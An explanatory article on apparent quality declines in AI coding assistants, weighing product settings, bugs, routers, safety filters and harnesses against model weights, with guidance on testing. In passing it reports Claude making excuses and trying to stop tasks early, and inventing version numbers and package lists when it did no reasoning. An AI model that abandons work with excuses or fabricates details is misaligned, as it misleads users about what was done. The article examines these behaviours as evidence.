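The changes affected different people on different days. The table shows what three imaginary programmers using Opus 4.6 would have experienced:

| Date | Default effort, no breaks | Default effort, back from a long lunch | High effort, no breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Less reasoning | Less reasoning | Normal |
| 1 April | Less reasoning | Less reasoning, forgetful | Normal |
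| 9 April | Normal | Forgetful | Normal |
| 13 April | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 18 April | Word limits | Word limits | Word limits |

If these three users compared notes on 1 April, one would report a serious decline, another a mild one and the third no change. They would probably attribute the difference to luck or prompting skill. Anthropic had the same difficulty on a larger scale. It began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its staff didn't reproduce the problem in evaluations or in their own use.

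Users disagreed in much the same way. In the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, many programmers described a steep decline, while some who split their work into small, closely defined steps had noticed no change. One commenter pointed to an independent quality tracker that showed no problem. If such a tracker starts a new session for every test, it can't detect a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour.

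Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that demand stretched its infrastructure but denies ever intentionally degrading its models. Lower effort saves computing power, so the effort cut is consistent with both the users' suspicion and Anthropic's denial. The caching bug doesn't fit the rationing theory, because it made Anthropic process more text.

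Outside figures on the size of the decline are weak. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. Nolan doesn't describe how the team combined these or whether the tasks stayed the same. The article also cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%. That is almost no change, and the two models have different weights.

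### What one team's logs showed

The most detailed outside evidence came from a widely read complaint on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the account's owner as Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo filed the complaint on 2 April, three weeks before Anthropic's explanation. The logs came from Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik, who posted the full report, written by Claude Opus 4.6, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

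It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four software projects between 30 January and 1 April. Its main finding is that Claude increasingly edited code without reading it first.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

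Edits to unread files are a good measure for this purpose because they come from a record of what the program did and don't depend on anyone's mood. They also suggest how errors arise. Without reading the file, Claude might add a function that already exists elsewhere in it or insert code in the middle of a comment.

The dates don't fit Anthropic's explanation well. Claude read 5.2 files per edit in the week of 9 February and 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The amount of thinking also seems to have fallen before that change. Each block of thinking has a signature, a string whose length correlates closely with the length of the thinking. From these signatures, the report estimates that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters at the start of February to 720 by late February. The median was about 560 characters around the time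 of the effort cut and 600 a week later, so the cut had no visible effect in these logs.

That may be because the default didn't apply to Vanik, who wrote in the *Issue* discussion that the decline persisted with effort set to max and adaptive thinking off. According to vibecodehq, Laurenzo also found that no combination of effort settings fixed it.

Part of the February decline may come from a change of model. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, says Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February with adaptive thinking as the default. The report's best period for thinking ended on 8 February, so those results probably came from an older model with different weights. The early decline therefore can't be used to judge how a product setting affected Opus 4.6.

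Vanik's work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to often more than ten by March, across more projects. According to the report, requests to the model rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while user prompts stayed at about 5,600 to 5,700. Nearly every prompt needs at least one request, so February's 5,608 prompts should have produced far more than 1,498 requests. The February count must be incomplete, and the estimates of wasted computing that depend on it are unreliable.

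A script Vanik wrote detected Claude making excuses or trying to stop early 173 times in 17 days, compared with zero before 8 March. The zero is weak evidence that the behaviour was new, because Vanik wrote the script in response to that behaviour and added phrases to it as they came up.

### What Anthropic confirmed and disputed

Cherny replied to the complaint on 6 April. He confirmed that Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking in February and lowered the default effort in March, and he said the company had evaluated both carefully. He disputed the report's claim about a third change, which hid Claude's thinking from users during the same weeks. According to Cherny, this change affected only the display, and an analysis of stored transcripts could mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking.

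The signature estimates partly address that objection, because they don't need the text of the thinking. They also support Cherny on the main point, because estimated thinking was about as long after Anthropic hid it as just before. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the signatures still tracked the length of the thinking once it was hidden, since the report could compare the two only while the thinking was visible.

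The report also suggests that Anthropic gave users less thinking at busy times, but its figures don't clearly support this. After the thinking became hidden, the estimated amount of thinking was higher during US working hours than outside them, and the most dramatic hourly figure is based on only 13 blocks.

According to vibecodehq, Cherny was asked whether he knew of any other internal change that could have caused the decline, and he said there was none. The caching bug had been active for 11 days by then, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. His answer may well have been honest, since the company was still looking for the cause, but it shows that a vendor's denial during an investigation is weak evidence.

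### Invented details on turns without reasoning

About five hours after that first reply, Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, described a different problem. A user had sent in five conversations in which Claude made things up. Cherny wrote that all the requests had used high effort, so the lower default wasn't the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

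The model invented a version number for the payment service Stripe, part of the identifier for a saved piece of code, and a list of software packages. A model can write such details fluently even when they are wrong, and a programmer would normally look them up. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested a setting that fixes the reasoning budget.

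This is one of the clearest reported links between missing reasoning and confident fabrication in a real product, but it covers only five conversations, and nobody reran the same turns with reasoning switched on. One user who tried the workaround reported a huge improvement, while the user who had submitted the conversations still got poor results. Anthropic's later account doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes of the decline.

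It is also hard to say whether the model or the product caused this kind of error. Anthropic chose a mode in which the model sets its own amount of reasoning, but the weights produced the wrong amount.

### Routers and the GPT-5 launch

A router, which is separate from the model that answers, makes a similar decision by predicting how much work each request needs. It can waste time and money by sending an easy question to a slow reasoning model, or risk a wrong answer by sending a hard question to a fast model.

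Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions, of which 100 are hard, and a router sends each one to either a fast model or a reasoning model. Both models miss 2% of the easy questions. The fast model misses 70% of the hard ones, while the reasoning model misses 15%. The router identifies 80 of the 100 hard questions and sends those to the reasoning model.

| Routing | Errors on easy questions | Errors on hard questions | Total |
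|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything to the reasoning model | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Working router | 18 | 26 | 44 |
| Everything to the fast model | 18 | 70 | 88 |

In this example, a router that gets stuck on the fast model doubles the number of errors. A user who asks mainly hard questions would notice a much larger change, and the product could still show the same model name.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a bug in the "autoswitcher" sent some requests to weaker models, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5 Faults and Restores GPT-4 Access*. The company apologised publicly, began work on a fix, and gave paying customers access to the older GPT-4o again.

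Many people also disliked GPT-5's colder tone, and OpenAI promised settings to change it. Complaints about tone aren't evidence of wrong answers, so the number of complaints at launch doesn't measure how much the router reduced accuracy. Later versions of ChatGPT let subscribers choose the reasoning model, which avoids some routing errors, but only if the user recognises that a question is hard.

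### Safety filters that change the model

A safety filter can also send a prompt to a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered many of the flagged prompts. Developers who called Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had chosen to send flagged prompts to Opus 4.8.

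This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to an Anthropic figure cited by the blogger Velosa. It was much more common on technical tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that it happened in about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index and about 35% in Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks.

An overall score can hide the effect. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 75.14% on its main index when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result from 93.18% to 55.56%. A chemist and an accountant could therefore form very different opinions of the same product.

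The newsletter also reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The filters were more likely to flag science tasks, which may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of the switch.

A refusal shows the user that there is a limit, but an answer from the weaker model may contain an error that Fable 5 would have avoided. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic's apps showed a notice when they switched to the weaker model. But Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

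### Later reports about OpenAI's models

OpenAI admitted that GPT-5.5 had performed worse for about 48 hours in May 2026, but didn't explain why. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's programming assistant Codex, wrote that the team had found and fixed two issues that could have caused the decline. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* notes that no formal postmortem followed. The admission is good evidence that something went wrong, but the cause could have been the prompt, the routing or the computers that run the model.

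In July 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had measurements showing a smaller context window, but less evidence of worse answers. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the window fell from 353,400 tokens to 258,400, a cut of 27%, without an announcement. A smaller window makes the harness condense long sessions earlier, which gives it more chances to lose an instruction. But the cut would not have affected sessions that stayed below 258,400 tokens.

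Codex also became slower. Between 12 and 19 July, the average time to complete a request rose from 17.95 to 59.26 seconds, and the slowest tenth of requests took at least 154 seconds, up from about 33. The delay doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. It also doesn't show that the model was thinking more, since requests may have been waiting for a free computer.

The evidence is weakest for GPT-6 Astra, which drew complaints within days of its release in September 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a Chinese report, relays claims that Astra had become less intelligent, especially for people writing in Chinese, and that OpenAI was sending some of their requests to weaker models. It also says some users noticed an improvement after an update on 15 September. The report quotes no statement from OpenAI and gives no test scores.

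The report does recommend a web page for testing whether Astra is really answering. The page asks for random choices and compares them with those of known GPT models, since a language model asked for random numbers tends to favour some over others. This might detect a switch to different weights, but the report gives no error rate for the test, and a match wouldn't rule out lower effort or a shorter context. Until someone compares Astra's answers under known settings, these complaints can't establish why users were unhappy.

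### Faults in the computers that run the model

Errors can also increase when the weights, prompt and effort level all stay the same. A fault in serving (running the weights on a company's computers) can produce text that the model would normally be very unlikely to write.

In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of that model's requests. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a compiler error that could make the system skip the most likely next token.

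Suppose a model gives "Paris" a 95% chance of being the next word and "Lyon" 3%. If the server drops the most likely option, the answer may be "Lyon", even though the weights gave the right city a much higher probability. Raising the reasoning effort or resending the conversation history wouldn't fix this error, because the fault is in the server.

These faults also affected developers who called the models directly. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic quickly established that direct access was unaffected, which suggested that the problem lay in Claude Code's settings, history and instructions.

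### Whether users should know about a changed default

No default effort level suits every user. High effort made Claude Code seem frozen to some people, and medium effort made it seem less intelligent to others. Cherny argued in the *Issue* discussion that medium was the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users. He also said that Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog box that let users opt out, and had displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program.

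Nolan reports that critics replied that Anthropic hadn't made the change prominent enough. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic added more notices, which partly supports the critics. Some of those users may have been satisfied with medium, but people can't make an informed choice without knowing how much a setting affects hard tasks, and a notice that medium is faster doesn't include that information. A useful notice would give the old and new settings, the measured loss on difficult work and a way to switch back.

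Anthropic couldn't have announced the caching bug, because it didn't know about it. For future changes that might reduce intelligence, it promises broader evaluations, longer trial periods and gradual releases. It will also have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. Gradual releases limit the harm from a bad change, but two customers may get different settings on the same day, which makes their experiences harder to compare unless Anthropic tells them which settings they have.

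The case for disclosure is strongest when a company deliberately weakens an answer. Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page documentation for Fable 5 that it would, without telling users, limit the model's effectiveness on some requests about building advanced AI. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that it would avoid helping those most willing to break its rules. A researcher who got a weakened answer could have mistaken it for the model's best work. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these limits visible, according to Goldman. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical essay, records the reversal in an update dated 11 June, two days after the release.

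Vanik's report proposes showing the number of thinking tokens with each response, even if the thinking itself stays hidden. That would let users see that an answer with an invented version number involved no reasoning, and it could have revealed the effect of the lower default. It wouldn't reveal a 25-word limit in a hidden prompt or the harness's deletion of earlier reasoning.

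## How to tell a product cause from a model cause

If an assistant makes fewer errors at high effort than at low effort, the lower setting caused some of its errors. But a better model might have avoided the same errors at low effort, so it is just as reasonable to blame the model. To see both causes, a tester also has to compare different models at the same settings.

### Two comparisons and an interaction

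The smallest complete test gives the same questions to two models at two settings. These invented figures are the shares of questions answered correctly:

| | Low effort | High effort | Gain from effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older model | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Newer model | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 20 points | 40 points | |

More effort helps both models, but it helps the newer one three times as much. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one change depends on the other. Its size here is 30 − 10 = 20 points. Without an interaction, a tester could add the two separate effects to get the combined gain. Here the separate gains of 20 and 10 points add up to only 30, but the newer model at high effort is 50 points ahead of the older one at low effort.

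Everything else has to stay the same, including the questions, the tools and the grading. The method also works with one model and two product settings.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 at six effort levels in each of two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI did in its July experiment.

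| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The average score was 44.7% in the Standard harness and 98.3% in the Provider Adapter. Going from low to max effort added 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. Someone who had used only the Standard harness would therefore think effort matters far more than someone who had used only the Provider Adapter.

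This is probably because more effort helps a model work out the game again before each move, which it has to do only if the harness has discarded its earlier reasoning.

Total cost also fell with more reasoning, whereas the cost of a single answer rises. In the Standard harness, the run without reasoning was the most expensive, at $49,791, and the run at max effort was the cheapest, at $26,098. With the Provider Adapter, the cost fell from $23,457 to $17,332. A model that works out how to play a game probably wastes fewer moves, so limiting reasoning to save money can make a long task more expensive.

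Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. Perhaps with reasoning off it put more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness kept. The difference could also be partly chance, because ARC Prize takes each score from a single run.

### Why no single percentage is "due to the product"

Between its worst setup (low effort, Standard harness) and max effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra gained 81.1 points. How many of those points the harness gets credit for depends on which change comes first:

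| Order of changes | Credited to the harness | Credited to effort |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effort first, then harness | 35.9 points | 45.2 points |
| Harness first, then effort | 80.5 points | 0.6 points |

Switching the harness accounts for 99% of the improvement if it comes before raising effort and 44% if it comes after. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them, which gives 58.2 points to the harness and 22.9 to effort, is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of any real change. A company running Astra at low effort would gain 80.5 points by switching harness, and a company already at max would gain 35.9.

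The same problem arises in dividing errors between the product and the model. Suppose that out of 100 errors, a better setting would have prevented 60 and a better model would have prevented 70, with 40 errors in both groups. The product then caused 60% of the errors and the model caused 70%, in the sense that changing that one thing would have prevented them. The percentages add up to 130% because the 40 errors that needed both a weak model and a tight limit are counted twice.

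Astra's score of 98% also leaves only two points for more effort to add, so harder games might show a benefit from effort in the Provider Adapter as well. The drop from 99.9% at high effort to 98.4% at xhigh means little. The set that ARC Prize uses for official scores has 55 games, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*. If each counts equally, one game is worth 1.8 points, which is more than the 1.5-point drop.

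The Provider Adapter also changes two settings at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction. A player can learn everything it needs by playing, but no harness setting lets a model work out a birthday that its weights don't contain. On factual questions, the choice of model may matter far more than it does here, as it did for the two Claude models on HalluHard.

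### What newer weights add

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the same games in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize. Astra's lowest score was about 40 times as high. Astra's weights therefore made a very large difference without the Provider Adapter, although ARC Prize may have adjusted the Standard harness between the two tests.

Recordings of the games give some idea of what the older models lacked. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had to copy a pattern by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By its fourth move it knew which control turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another control dip the container, but it never combined the two into a plan. The harness had hardly any history to delete after six moves, so truncation is an unlikely cause, though the model may have played worse because it lost its reasoning after each move.

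Astra wrote itself much better notes. It invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. One note recorded the turn number, Astra's position and direction, and that it was carrying nothing. The Standard harness keeps notes, so they made up for part of what it discarded. Better weights can therefore reduce the damage from a product limit, which is another reason not to treat the two causes as separate amounts.

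Newer models may also gain more when a product removes a limit. The table below compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in OpenAI's July experiment, both at max effort. The last column shows the share of the gap between the first score and 100% that the better harness closed.

| Model | Basic harness | Reasoning kept, history condensed | Gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 29% |
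| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% | 96% |

The comparison is rough because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on the others. But Sol's remaining gap of more than 60 points is a reason not to assume that a product fix will be enough for every model.

### The dispute over which harness is fair

OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings a company uses in its own products, because few users of OpenAI's models would encounter a harness that deletes the reasoning. OpenAI also says it had traced low scores on another public benchmark to the same cause.

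ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to give every company's model the same simple interface. The interface supplies all the information needed to solve the games, and the model decides what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. On this view, a model that fails because it took poor notes has shown a real weakness.

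Responding to OpenAI's results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings open to all developers but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Tuning a harness to particular games can produce a high score that doesn't carry over to others. The blog Noqta reported that a harness tuned to particular public games took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game but 0% on another.

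Giving every model the same interface doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. Even an identical harness that discards old reasoning would hurt a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than it would hurt a model trained without it.

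Letting each company choose its settings creates the opposite problem, because the models are then tested under different conditions. In The Decoder's headline, GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%. But Sol's score comes from OpenAI's harness, while Opus's is an official score, so the result can't show which model has the better weights.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses and labels each one, which is better than choosing one harness. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a company's customers will get if its app keeps the model's reasoning, and the Standard score is closer if the app discards it.

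### Removing a limit and adding help

If a model scores higher because the harness keeps its reasoning, the product was limiting an ability the model already had. A higher score doesn't show this if it comes from outside help, such as a code interpreter, a second model that checks the first, or a set of expert notes, even though the model's weights are unchanged in both cases. The tenant would remove a limit by resending the deleted lease, but would be adding help by attaching a lawyer's summary of it.

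NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from a baseline of 30% to 100%, completing all 183 levels of the 25 public games. AVO gives the model a lasting memory, which partly removes a limit, but it also adds help: tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that can intervene when progress stalls. NVIDIA concludes that system design, and not model capability alone, can produce frontier-level performance. That is fair as a claim about the whole system, but it doesn't mean that Opus 5 could have finished the games unaided if the standard setup had kept its history.

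The baseline is another reason for doubt, because it appears to be Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, in which case the two figures come from different games. Stanford AIMS Lab also relays ARC Prize's warning that scores on the public games don't validly measure progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games. ARC Prize lists another system with 100% on the public games in its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and warns there that it can't vouch for scores that developers report themselves.

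The same caution applies to Schema, another harness for these games. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a design called PRO-LONG reached scores similar to those of two specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler, while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. PRO-LONG saves the history in an outside log and retrieves only the parts it needs. The similar scores suggest that access to the history provides much of the benefit, and that Schema's extra work may not be necessary.

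But PRO-LONG also helps the model by letting it run code. When ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze full of guards, then wrote others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

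Agno, which makes software for building agents, reports that a small model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 after it read a stronger model's notes on the games. The small model's weights were the same in both runs, but the notes helped it by supplying the stronger model's discoveries, so its first score wasn't the result of a product limit.

More tools don't always produce a better score. In *Continual Harness*, Karten ran the same model with the same game interface in two harnesses. Hermes, which let the model run code, read files, store memories and search old sessions, scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. Karten's own harness scored 20.54% and cost $774.

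The distinction matters when someone has to decide what to fix. If a wrong sum disappears once the assistant has a calculator, the company should probably add the calculator. But the model's arithmetic is still unreliable, and the error may return in any product without a calculator.

### How many tasks it takes to see a small change

A change from 17.5% to 98.0% is obvious, but most product changes have much smaller effects, which neither users nor companies can judge by impression.

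If an assistant's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, the number of tasks needed to detect the fall is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a fall that is real (80% power). With these rates, the calculation is

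n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

A tester therefore needs about 2,900 tasks for the old version and another 2,900 for the new one. The number depends mostly on the size of the fall:

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Tasks needed per version |
|---:|---:|
| 79% | 25,600 |
| 77% | 2,900 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 60% | 80 |

A programmer who gives each version 50 tasks has almost no chance of measuring a three-point fall. The worse version would do at least as well as the better one in about two out of five such comparisons.

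The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. A hundred questions in one long chat don't count as a hundred tasks, because a bad guess early on can spoil many later answers. Using a separate chat for each task avoids this.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because the tester only has to look at those where the result changed. If 5% of tasks go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, the net fall is still three points, but about 600 tasks are enough to detect it. A company can easily do this with a fixed set of tasks, but most users can't, because they rarely give an assistant the same job twice and may no longer have access to the old version.

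Companies have more data but still miss small drops in performance, as Anthropic did with its word limits for Claude Code. They also need enough hard tasks to test separately, since an overall average can hide drops on those tasks.

### When the assistant hasn't changed

Users can also think an assistant has become worse when it hasn't, because people tend to give it harder work as they come to trust it. If it succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, a user whose tasks are 80% easy will see a success rate of 82%. Once half of that user's tasks are hard, the rate drops to 70%, even though the weights and settings haven't changed.

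People also remember selectively. A wrong answer that wastes someone's afternoon is easier to recall than twenty right ones, and after reading that a model has become worse, people may start noticing mistakes they would have ignored a month earlier. Public complaints are selective too. If an assistant gets 20% of questions wrong and a million people each ask it five unrelated questions, about 320 of them will get five wrong answers in a row by chance. Those people have the most reason to post about it, and they will have genuine screenshots of the errors.

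Prompts also change without anyone intending it. A user may write shorter requests after months of practice, or forget about a saved instruction to be concise. A programmer's project grows, so the same request now comes with more files. Some facts go out of date, so a model that gave the right voting deadline in spring may give the wrong one in autumn.

The best protection is a small set of saved tasks with known answers, collected before anyone suspects a problem. Someone who starts testing only after a terrible day will usually see an improvement the next day, because a terrible day is usually followed by a more ordinary one. It also helps if the grader doesn't know which version produced each answer.

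### Tests through a developer interface

Many researchers test models through a developer interface because it lets them send thousands of questions and control the settings. Their results apply to the model with the instructions and tools they supplied, and may not hold for the app with the same name.

This became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents a test of seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline or a required step. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was outdated or wrong, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

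According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes several features of its consumer app, Claude.ai. A system prompt adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation. When someone asks about registration, polling places or election dates, the app shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. If web search is on, Claude can look up current facts. In Anthropic's tests, two models searched on 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms.

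The neutrality instructions probably have little effect on whether the assistant gives the right deadline. The banner gives the voter a way to discover a wrong answer but doesn't correct it, and a tester who grades only the text would miss the banner. Search could change the answer. As States United's *AI and Elections* points out, voting rules differ between states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election, so a model working from memory is likely to get some wrong.

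If the nonprofit is right that the web interface did about as badly, the missing features explain little of Claude's error rate. To settle the dispute, someone could send the same questions to the same Claude model through both routes on the same day and record whether each answer used search. If errors fell only when search ran, the cause would be outdated knowledge in the weights that the product had not supplemented.

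Gardner also reports that the choice of platform mattered more than the choice of question. A platform combines a model and a product, so the ranking can help a voter choose an app, but it can't show whether Claude's weights contain less information about elections than ChatGPT's.

In a 2024 Las Vegas Sun article, the organisers of an earlier election test warned that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots. They had tested the models through those interfaces with about 50 experts and found that half of the answers were inaccurate.

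Developer access is also limited. According to an article republished by O'Reilly, a full record of the reasoning would show whether a model misunderstood the question, made a faulty step or picked the wrong final token by chance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provide only summaries of the reasoning. The probabilities of the alternative tokens would also show whether the model was nearly undecided, but according to the article, Anthropic has never provided these and OpenAI stopped with its GPT-5 models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see both the full reasoning and the probabilities.

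### Checks a user can run

A user with one wrong answer can't run 2,900 tasks and doesn't need to. Finding out why one question fails is much easier than measuring a small change in average quality, because changing a single setting can turn consistent failure on that question into consistent success.

The first step is to find the right answer in a reliable source and save the assistant's wrong answer, along with the model's name, the effort level and whether search was on. The next is to regenerate the answer a few times without changing anything. If it is sometimes right, the error is partly due to chance, and one good answer after a change of settings won't prove that the change fixed it.

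Then the user can put the question in a new chat, with every document and condition it needs in one message. This new chat becomes the baseline for the other checks, each of which changes one thing:

| Change | If the answer becomes right, the likely cause was |
|---|---|
| A new chat with everything in one message | The old history: deleted text, a poor summary or clutter |
| Higher effort | Too little reasoning |
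| No request for a short answer, including in saved instructions | Too little room for working or caveats |
| Web search, or the relevant passage pasted in | Knowledge missing from the weights |
| Another model at similar settings | The first model's weights, or a hidden setting that differs between the models |

Five runs of each version are often enough to detect a large effect. If the answer is wrong all five times before the change and right all five times after it, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. If the number of right answers rises from one in five to four in five, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time, so more runs are needed.

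If the new chat fixes the problem, the user can return to the old one and ask for the exact wording of the clause the answer depended on. If the model invents a quotation or says the text is missing, that suggests the product had deleted or condensed it, while a correct quotation suggests the model had the text and failed to use it. This isn't certain, because some apps let the model search the full chat, and a direct request may trigger a search that the original question didn't.

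Asking the assistant why it made the mistake is much less useful. It usually can't see its effort setting or what the harness has removed, and it may offer a convincing explanation anyway.

Developers can tell the causes apart better than app users can, because they can lock in a model version, write their own instructions, and check the reasoning-token count and whether the answer hit a length limit. If an app user still gets the wrong answer after every other check in the table, but not after changing the model, the error most likely comes from the weights, though a hidden system prompt or a router could still be responsible.
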